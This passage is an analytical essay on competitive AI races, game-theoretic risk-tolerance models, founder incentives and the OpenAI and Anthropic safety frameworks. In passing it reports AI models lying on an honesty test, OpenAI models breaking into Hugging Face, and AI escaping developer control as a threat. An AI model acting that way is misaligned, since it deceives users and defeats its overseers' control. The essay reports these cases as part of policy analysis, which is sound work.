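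Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know least about everyone's ability. The effect of information is more mixed in a later model, from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Countries that learn about their rivals compete less if they find that they are far apart, and harder if they find that they are close.

### Why a shared disaster may not slow the race

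Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares the payoffs of the side that releases AGI first with those of the side that comes second. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of ruin to each side and I the cost of releasing it. If the second side gets nothing from a rival's success, then

leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D.

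Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, because a catastrophe harms the follower as much as the leader. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's cancels this loss and leaves πV − I. Each side therefore wants to move first whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

Suppose π is 0.9, D is 900 and I is 9. Each side would rather lead than follow once V passes 10. A developer without rivals would wait until V passed 110, because it would count the expected loss of 90 from ruin. A planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until V passed 210. Tan calls the range between 10 and 110 the "suicide region", where both sides rush to release a system they expect to leave them worse off. At V = 50, for example, the leader expects to lose 54 and the follower 90, while each would get 0 if neither released anything.

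A worse disaster makes this region larger. If D doubles to 1,800, a developer without rivals would wait until V reached 210, but competing developers would still rush at 10. Tan therefore predicts that a limited AI disaster, sometimes called a "warning shot", would slow the race only if it led governments to change the payoffs, not by frightening people.

One way to change them is to make whoever releases an unsafe system pay an extra penalty. A penalty of 2D, or 1,800 in the example, would raise the rivals' threshold for rushing from 10 to 210, the same as the planner's. Tan proposes that developers put up the money beforehand and forfeit it if they release AGI without an independent safety certificate. But Tan's formula charges the penalty only if the system turns out to be unsafe. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but says that smaller sums would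 still help. In the example, a penalty of 90 would raise the threshold only to 20.

Developers could also share the prize. If the follower gets a fraction S of AGI's value, the advantage of leading shrinks to (1 − 2S)πV − I. With an equal split, there is no reason to rush. In the example, the follower would need about 48% of the prize to bring the threshold up to 210. Under one proposal, a windfall clause, developers would agree in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI.

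Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly the whole prize, but even if the follower got a quarter of it, rivals would still rush once V passed 20. The result depends more on the assumption that the race is already under way, because then a developer that holds back lets its rival go first, with the same chance of ruin.

Suppose instead that one developer's restraint might lead its rival to hold back too. At V = 50, a developer that releases its system expects to lose 54. If it holds back, it loses 90 on average when its rival goes ahead and nothing when the rival also holds back. Holding back is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival follows suit is above 40%. The size of the disaster, which doesn't affect the choice of a developer that expects no restraint from others, matters again here, because if D were ten times larger, a 4% chance would be enough.

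Tan argues that competition is already eroding safety, and points out that in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI. The closure fits the model, but the team's two leaders had just resigned, and a company might close a team for reasons other than competition.

### When restraint can hold

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion with a model that starts earlier. Two countries each choose between a steady pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country speeds up, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the steady pace while its rival speeds up still wins with probability x, which is below a half.

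Speeding up alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. If c is 10, both countries speed up whatever the other does, although each would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 40, neither country wants to be the first to speed up, so a steady pace is stable.

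But mutual racing is also stable at c = 40. Once one country has sped up, both bear the 40 anyway, and staying slow only lowers the other's chance of winning. A large shared danger therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Tan replies that this model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating. In both models, a player that is sure its rival will race should race too.

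In a longer version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and the players earn money from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and steady development earns more in the meantime than abandoning restraint. The second condition looks hard for companies to meet, because a developer that releases a better model can immediately take its rivals' customers. Abraham and colleagues stress that each side also needs a way to check what the other is doing. They model the players as countries and assume that governments steer their companies, so the results apply only loosely to OpenAI or Anthropic.

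### Whether more rivals make it worse

Economists disagree about what happens when more companies join the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, which makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, for the same reason as in Tan's suicide region.

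According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm could convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them could end up better off. Giving firms more resources can also improve safety when there are few of them, because they can spend more on both speed and precautions.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. In its model, developers choose how tightly to restrict their AI. Looser restrictions make a system stronger, and the developer with the loosest restrictions sets the chance of catastrophe for everyone. The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This fraction is 0.25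 for two developers and 0.16 for five, because a small improvement is less likely to decide the contest when there are more competitors. As long as the prize is small compared with the loss from catastrophe, two developers are therefore more reckless than five. A single developer would still be safer than either group.

The models differ in what it means to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a race won by the first firm to reach a finish line. In Polborn's contest every developer ends up with a product, and the strongest product has the best chance of winning. Companies that sell rival chatbots look more like Polborn's developers, while an effort to be the first to build an AI that could improve itself looks more like the race. It is therefore unclear whether the public should want more frontier developers or fewer, though in both models some competition is more dangerous than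 none.

In Polborn's model, a company that is stricter than its loosest rival puts itself at a disadvantage without making anybody safer, so in a stable outcome all companies are equally loose. How loose they can be depends only on the developer with the largest prize, W. A company with an unusually small W would therefore do little to protect the public unless it could also change what its rivals do.

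### Who owns the prize

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 put a price on part of W. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Each of the company's seven founders is worth about $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). A month earlier, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported that each held about 240 million shares, so a one-dollar rise in the share price makes each founder about $240 million richer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, also names early employees, Amazon and Google as winners.

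An extra dollar means less to someone who already has billions, so these sums are not W itself, but they can be roughly converted to it. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The lower figure is about $2,100 per person, or a 10% rise for someone who earns $20,000. Economists often assume that equal percentage gains are equally satisfying. On that assumption, doubling a $20 billion fortune is worth about seven times as much as the 10% rise. If the 10% rise is the ordinary person's gain of 1 in the running example, the founder has a W of about 7 and tolerates a risk of 8/107, or 7.5%.

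That figure could easily be wrong by a large factor. Longer and healthier lives would add to the ordinary person's gain and make W relatively smaller, while a founder might value power or fame far more than money, which would make W larger. Abraham and colleagues also cite a report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the AGI race. Brin was already one of the richest people in the world, so money is unlikely to have been his main motive.

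Control is worth something apart from money, and Anthropic's founders have arranged to keep it. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. At the prices reported in November, the seven founders' shares are together worth a little over 9% of the company. But Anthropic says in its prospectus that a company the founders set up owns a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters and has no claim on profits.

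This arrangement could help the public by letting the founders turn down a profitable but dangerous project without fear that other shareholders will remove them. It also makes the company's caution depend heavily on the founders' own W. The financially disinterested trust that elects most of the board is meant to provide a check, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees acting together can overrule it. Many of those employees own shares, so they have more to gain from winning than the trustees do.

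OpenAI's for-profit arm used to cap investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones. Anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled it, much like a windfall clause. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with a public benefit corporation that has ordinary shares and no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the board and a stake of about 26%, which still spreads some of the gains. But investors now keep their part of a windfall however large it is, so W is larger for them in exactly the outcomes where AGI would make its owners extremely rich.

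Google owns part of Anthropic, a rival, so its shareholders get some of the prize if Anthropic wins. That should reduce their enmity towards Anthropic, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense of the term. It may reduce enmity much less among the people who run Google DeepMind, whose standing and influence depend on their own systems. Anthropic says its non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic business partners, so such investors can share in its profits with little say over its decisions.

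So far the market has not been close to winner-takes-all. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than its competitors' during a period in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue still grew 45% over the quarter, to $16.8 billion. Anthropic had recently overtaken OpenAI in valuation, as The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports, so even a large lead can be lost.

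AI that improves itself could end that pattern by letting a small lead grow quickly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this kind of self-improvement the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Developers' incentive to race therefore depends on what they expect to gain once AI can improve itself, and today's market share is a poor guide to how they will divide those gains.

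### Giving the money away

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. At the private share price in October, the pledge could have been worth nearly $80 billion (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). After the listing it was worth $112 billion, and the company describes it as voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Anthropic also matches employees' donations by up to three to one.

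In theory, pledges can make a race much safer, because each team loses less when a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds them to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If every team binds itself to give away 80% of the prize, and all of them value the causes as highly as their own success, enmity falls to a fifth of its former level. For the five developers with W = 4 who can see one another's progress, the chance of disaster would drop from 9% to about 2%. If the teams valued the donations only half as much, enmity would fall to a third.

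The Anthropic pledge lacks most of the features that make this work. The founders can withdraw it, it covers their own shares rather than the company's profits, and it doesn't bind OpenAI or Google. A rival has less to fear from Anthropic winning only if it expects the founders to keep their word and likes the causes they choose. The pledge also doesn't change who controls the technology.

The pledge may not even weaken the founders' wish for a higher share price. If equal percentage gains are equally satisfying, doubling a fortune is worth the same to someone who keeps a fifth of it as to someone who keeps it all. A founder who cares only about charity also has a reason to win, since the pledge rose in value with the shares, by more than $30 billion in a month. For such a founder, W is the good the money could do, which could be a stronger motive than buying another house or yacht.

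The pledge is better evidence of what kind of people the founders are. Someone who gives away $16 billion probably cares about more than personal wealth, and may care more about strangers whom a catastrophe would harm. But the founders give up little until they donate the money. Large, irrevocable donations would be much more convincing.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation offers a similar test. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to consider humanity's long-term benefit might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If they did, the founders gave up money to keep that duty, which would suggest that W is smaller, or at least depends less on wealth. Any such discount is hard to detect at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and nobody can observe what investors would have paid for an otherwise identical company without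 the duty.

Revenue that a developer gave up for safety would be stronger evidence, because the company could not get it back. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. That doesn't show the company is unwilling, since few companies would advertise sacrifices to prospective shareholders. The size of the sacrifice also matters. A safety delay that cost Anthropic $500 million, about 3% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would show that the company places some value on safety, but a company with a large W could afford it.

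## The argument that someone worse would build it anyway

Even a developer with nothing to gain privately might knowingly build something dangerous if it expected a less careful company to build it otherwise. This is the *replacement argument*, which predates OpenAI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

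Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone will soon build the technology whether or not this developer takes part.
2. The likely alternative builder is less careful.
3. The developer's participation does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit of its greater care.
4. Working at the frontier lets the developer improve how its rivals behave.

The best statement of the fourth premise is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company can therefore reduce the risk from everybody's models by publishing its safety methods, setting an example and arguing for regulation.

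Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The pressure on rivals comes largely from competition for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

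Amodei also considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed AI could be made safe.

### How a rival changes tolerated risk

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 99, the public in the running example tolerates a risk of 1%, provided that nobody else builds the system if the developer holds back. Suppose instead that a rival then goes ahead with probability r, and that the rival's system causes a catastrophe with probability q. Going ahead is worth (1 − p)(G + W) − pL to the developer, as before. Holding back is now worth r((1 − q)G − qL), because the developer shares in whatever the rival brings about. The two are equal at

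p\* = [G + W − r((1 − q)G − qL)]/(G + W + L).

With no private prize, this is an average of the old limit and the rival's risk, weighted by r:

p\* = (1 − r)G/(G + L) + rq.

If the rival is certain to go ahead, the limit is simply q, since any system safer than the rival's is an improvement.

| Chance that a rival goes ahead (r) | Rival's risk (q) | Limit with no private prize | Limit with W = 4 |
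|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 13.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 23.1% |

If a rival is certain to build a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a developer that would otherwise accept a risk of at most 1% will accept up to 10%, even if it is neither greedy nor reckless. The public would reason the same way if it could not stop the rival, since it too would prefer an 8% risk to a 10% one.

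But a government can change r, and a single company mostly can't. Suppose the developer's own system carries an 8% risk. Its expected value is 0.92 − 7.92 = −7, compared with −9 for the rival's system and 0 if nobody builds anything. Building is therefore an improvement of 2 for a company that assumes the rival will build regardless, but a loss of 7 for a government that could stop both. The company and the government can agree on every fact and care equally about everyone's survival, and still reach opposite conclusions because they have different options.

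The government doesn't need complete control. With these numbers, the 8% system is an improvement for the public only if r, the rival's chance of going ahead, is above about 78%. A law that cut r to 50% would lower the public's limit to 5.5%, so the public should then refuse the 8% system. If the law stopped only the careful developer, r would stay at 100% and the 10% rival would build the system instead.

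This affects how much an outsider can learn from a developer's advice. If small risks are all equally likely, the public can follow a developer's go-ahead as long as the developer's limit is no more than twice the public's. A developer with W = 4 has a limit of 13.5% when a rival is certain to build. If the public can't stop that rival, its own limit is 10%, so it can follow the developer's advice. A government that could stop everyone has a limit of 1%, which makes the same advice nearly useless to it.

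### Whether the technology would arrive anyway

A developer has less reason to hurry if a rival will build the technology eventually than if the rival is about to build it. Suppose holding back would delay AGI by a few years, and safety research in that time would cut the rival's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The highest risk the public should accept would then be 5%, so waiting for the rival would be better for the public than building a system with an 8% risk today.

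A single company can usually assume that it has a close rival. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly out of concern about starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. There are more frontier developers now, and it is hard to believe they would all stop because one did.

It is less safe to assume that nothing could stop a whole country's developers. The United States could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with one law. It has less power over Chinese developers, so the argument depends heavily on Amodei's point about authoritarian states. But American policy can still affect them, and Amodei himself recommends safety talks with China and limits on exports to it. If a domestic law and diplomacy left a 30% chance that some foreign developer would go ahead at a 10% risk, the public's limit would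 be 3.7%, which is well above 1% but far below 10%.

The chance that a rival goes ahead also depends on what developers believe about one another. Suppose two developers with W = 4 each put their own risk at 8% and the other's at 10%. By the formula, each should go ahead if it thinks the other is more than about 37% likely to do so. If both put that chance at 90%, both build, as each expected, whereas neither builds if both put it at 20%. A developer that says publicly that nobody can stop AI makes its rivals more likely to expect it to go ahead, and so more likely to go ahead themselves.

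Researchers at OpenAI saw the problem in these terms years ago. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe careful development as a collective action problem, in which many companies would like lower risks but none wants to bear the cost alone. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust between developers
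- large shared gains if everyone cooperates
- small losses for a company that cooperates when others do not
- small gains from taking advantage of others' restraint
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates

The last of these conditions clearly holds for a technology that could kill everyone. Trust is much scarcer, and the gains from overtaking a company that has paused may be enormous. Governments can improve some of these conditions, for example by checking what each company is doing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) accepts that keeping safety in step with capabilities will take both collective action by the labs and government measures that change their incentives.

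Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Treating rivals as unstoppable may be self-fulfilling too.

### Whether the rival would be less careful

If five developers each go ahead because they believe someone worse would otherwise take their place, at least one of them is wrong, unless a sixth developer is worse still. The least careful of the five can make the argument as sincerely as the most careful.

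The industry's history gives reason for doubt, because fears about one developer contributed to the creation of three more in eight years. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI the next year so that Google would not build advanced AI first. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, on the theory that by building AI carefully, a company could make the whole industry safer. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. That July he launched xAI, saying he would pause advanced AI if he could but that this did not seem realistic.

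The founders' good intentions were a poor guide to how careful their companies would be. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI's August 2025 safety framework said the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

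Gallagher reports less blatant lapses at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as highly capable at cyberattacks, but released it with safeguards that OpenAI said might not have met its framework's standard for such models. The company called the standard's wording ambiguous. Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system and at first pointed to safety tests of an older model. When asked again, Google said it had done more tests, but it did not publish them.

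These cases suggest that some developers are more careful than others, as the argument requires. They also suggest that a developer should be slow to assume it is one of the careful ones. It knows its own precautions in detail but learns about its rivals mainly from public statements and their failures.

A frontier developer also has a motive to think badly of its rivals. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same evidence from a real lawsuit and randomly assigned one to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The plaintiffs predicted a larger award from the judge than the defendants did, although everyone could earn money for an accurate guess. The difference was much smaller when people read the evidence before learning their side, but employees of a frontier developer already know which company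 they work for when they assess the evidence on AI safety.

Suppose two developers each have a true 8% risk of causing a catastrophe, but each estimates its own risk at 5% and the other's at 10%. Each believes that building the system instead of the other would halve the risk, when it would change nothing. If both build, and their systems fail independently, the total risk is about 15%.

A private prize makes the problem worse. A developer with W = 4 and a risk of 12% will go ahead if it is sure that a rival with a risk of 8.5% would otherwise do so. It would replace a safer builder with a more dangerous one, yet it could truthfully tell the public that somebody else was about to build the technology.

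A biased belief can still be correct, and outsiders could test some of these beliefs. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, independent experts who have access similar to employees'. If several companies gave the same experts this access, the experts could compare the companies' precautions far better than the companies can themselves.

### When the rival keeps building too

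The formula assumes that the careful developer takes its rival's place. In practice, new developers have joined the race without replacing the old ones. Whether adding a careful developer helps then depends on how the rival's behaviour changes. In the table, the rival's risk starts at 10%, the careful developer's is 5%, and the two systems fail independently.

| What happens | Total risk of catastrophe |
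|---|---|
| The careful developer stays out | 10% |
| It takes the rival's place | 5% |
| Both build, and the rival does not change | 14.5% |
| Both build, and the rival rushes, so its risk rises to 12% | 16.4% |
| Both build, and the rival copies better practices, so its risk falls to 5% | 9.75% |

To make up for the risk it adds, the careful developer has to cut its rival's risk roughly in half, which would be hard to do by setting a good example. It becomes much easier with more rivals. If there are four, each with a 10% risk, the careful developer needs to bring each of them down only to about 8.8%, because it adds its own risk once but improves all four. The "Race to the Top" is therefore most plausible when there are many rivals, as long as the careful developer influences all of them.

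There is some evidence of such influence. Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its own framework that December. By 2025 twelve companies had published or updated one, according to figures Gallagher takes from the *International AI Safety Report*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

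It is less clear that anyone had to build frontier AI to achieve this. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI credits the idea of responsible scaling policies to METR, which does not build frontier systems. METR's proposal might have had no effect without a developer willing to adopt it, so Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit. But a framework is only as useful as the precautions it leads to, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that the effect of these frameworks remains uncertain.

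A company's example can also lower standards. Anthropic wrote a thinner document to submit under California's law on safety frameworks instead of submitting its detailed policy. Gallagher says the document sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and expects other companies to copy this approach if the one with the best reputation for safety takes it.

Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension" over speed. A company in the lead has more influence over the others, but it also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A developer that cared only about improving its rivals' conduct might therefore choose to stay slightly behind them, giving up some influence to avoid accelerating the field. It might not even lose much commercially. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants to a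 market can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, and doing so would be very hard. The results of race models differ even on whether an extra competitor increases the danger. So the third premise has the least evidence on either side.

Staying at the frontier may also change the careful developer. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that cut into their returns. A company founded for safety would then have to behave more and more like its rivals to keep up. Amodei replies in effect that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Both claims could be true if those sacrifices have become rarer, or smaller relative to what is at stake.

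### Doing harm that would happen anyway

Philosophers discussed this kind of excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that someone else will if he refuses.

Glover's best-known example is about shares of harm that seem too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. In the next, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would notice what any one bandit took, but everyone goes just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the harm.

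A developer that adds even half a percentage point to the risk of extinction is in a similar position. Half a percent of eight billion lives is 40 million expected deaths. These risks also add up across companies, as in Shulman's argument about rivals that each count only their own share.

The weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits if an equally skilled person really would take the job, because refusing would then save nobody. Some people would refuse anyway. Glover discusses a principle drawn from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. The obvious reply is that if a careful person could prevent deaths by taking the job, refusing for the sake of one's conscience puts it ahead of other people's lives.

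Amodei claims that Anthropic's participation makes a positive difference, which takes more evidence to support than the claim that it makes no difference. A scientist who says "someone else would do it" needs only one willing replacement to be right, while a company that says it makes the world safer has to be right about its own risk, its rivals' risk and its effect on them.

Instead of building or quitting, a company could stay in the industry and actively support a law that binds every developer, which would reduce the chance of a competitor replacing it. How strongly developers support such laws is a better test of their sincerity than the argument itself, because a developer that regretted the race would want a way out of it.

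### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

The replacement argument also appears in the rules developers write for themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to first confirm rigorously that the rival has done this. OpenAI may then relax its safeguards in the same area of capability only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admits that it is making the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even without this clause, OpenAI's internal safety advisers consider rivals' systems when they judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient.

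The formula implies that a developer with no private prize and a rival that has already gone ahead should stay just safer than that rival. On its own, this rule would be dangerous. Suppose three developers have risks of 1%, 1% and 10%, for a total of about 12%. If the two careful ones let their risks rise to 9%, each would still be safer than the third, but the total would rise to about 25%.

The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but how well it does so depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, relaxing ChatGPT's block on the same request may add little risk. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger, whatever other companies' systems do, so a rival's carelessness about loss of control doesn't justify the same carelessness at OpenAI. OpenAI lists separate safeguards against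 malicious users and against misaligned models, but the clause doesn't distinguish between them.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when it appeared. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the more basic complaint that the framework "isn't much of a commitment." If that is right, OpenAI may have little need for a clause that lets it relax the framework.

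In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its April 2025 framework, after it found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's highest danger level for cyberattacks and after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the 2025 framework on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

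OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. It paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable models in training, which requires roughly 20% extra computing power. This suggests that OpenAI did not fully believe restraint was pointless, though it may have acted out of worry about another embarrassing break-in.

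### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic originally promised more than OpenAI did. GovAI explains that under the first version of Anthropic's policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if it was far enough from the dangerous thresholds or the required safeguards were ready.

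Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The company says it made the change in response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

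The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that every developer whose AI could automate the work of top research teams show that even attackers backed by powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and reviews by outside experts. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

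An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.
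- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A "highly capable" model here means roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that doubles the pace of AI progress.

These promises to delay follow the replacement formula closely. They apply when a rival is unlikely to go ahead soon (r is low) or when every rival is careful (q is low), and they lapse when a careless rival is close behind. So the commentary that found "no commitments, only statements of intent" in the third version of the policy goes a little too far. But a single careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise, and Anthropic judges both conditions itself, while admitting that it will often lack the information to be sure. Each promise requires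 clear or strong evidence, so the company is not bound when it is unsure.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and now defends the revision, argues that the change is smaller than it looks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this account, people who thought the company could not back out of its commitments had misread the policy.

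According to Gallagher, Karnofsky also argues that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced a costly slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic gave in to this pressure. Still, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

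In cheap-talk terms, a promise to pause can increase a developer's bias, because the developer has more reason to understate a danger if admitting it triggers an expensive pause. Without the automatic pause, the company has less to lose by being candid, but its candour no longer obliges it to act. The public gains from dropping the automatic pause only if somebody else, such as a regulator, can act on what the company reveals.

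Gallagher agrees with Anthropic about much of the problem, and writes that the old policy failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone". But Gallagher draws a different conclusion, and wants minimum standards that companies do not write for themselves, with independent checks of compliance. Anthropic also says outside bodies should probably decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough, but until they do, its policy leaves that decision with Anthropic.

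Anthropic can be stricter than its policy requires, which the policy has made explicit since April 2026. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing general release is easier for a company than pausing development, because it can keep training models and using them internally. The pause is still a rare chance to test the first premise of the replacement argument. If OpenAI and Google also slow down, rivals were less certain to press ahead than the argument assumes. If they use the time to win Anthropic's customers, the next company to consider a pause will find the argument harder to resist.

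## How much risk developers and the public are willing to accept

Two companies could face the same careless rival and the same potential private reward and still make different choices. One might think a catastrophe is less likely, care less about it happening, or be more willing to gamble. People tend to call all three "risk tolerance", but evidence can settle only the disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

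In the running example, a person who stands to gain 1 or lose 99 tolerates a risk of up to 1%. Someone who put about half as much weight on the loss (L = 49) would tolerate up to 1/50, or 2%. A third person might agree that the loss is 99 but dislike gambling, and go ahead only if the expected gain was at least twice the expected loss, which sets a limit of 1/(1 + 2 × 99), or about 0.5%. If all three think the risk is 1.5%, only the second goes ahead. If new tests then convince them that it is 0.4%, they all go ahead, even though their limits have not changed.

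### The odds that developers give

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei disliked the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). The 25% figure is the top of the 10% to 25% range mentioned earlier.

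Elon Musk has put the chance of an AI catastrophe as high as 20%. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." It was only a passing comment, but in it Musk addressed both how likely a bad outcome is and how much he would mind one, and few voters would find his answer reassuring.

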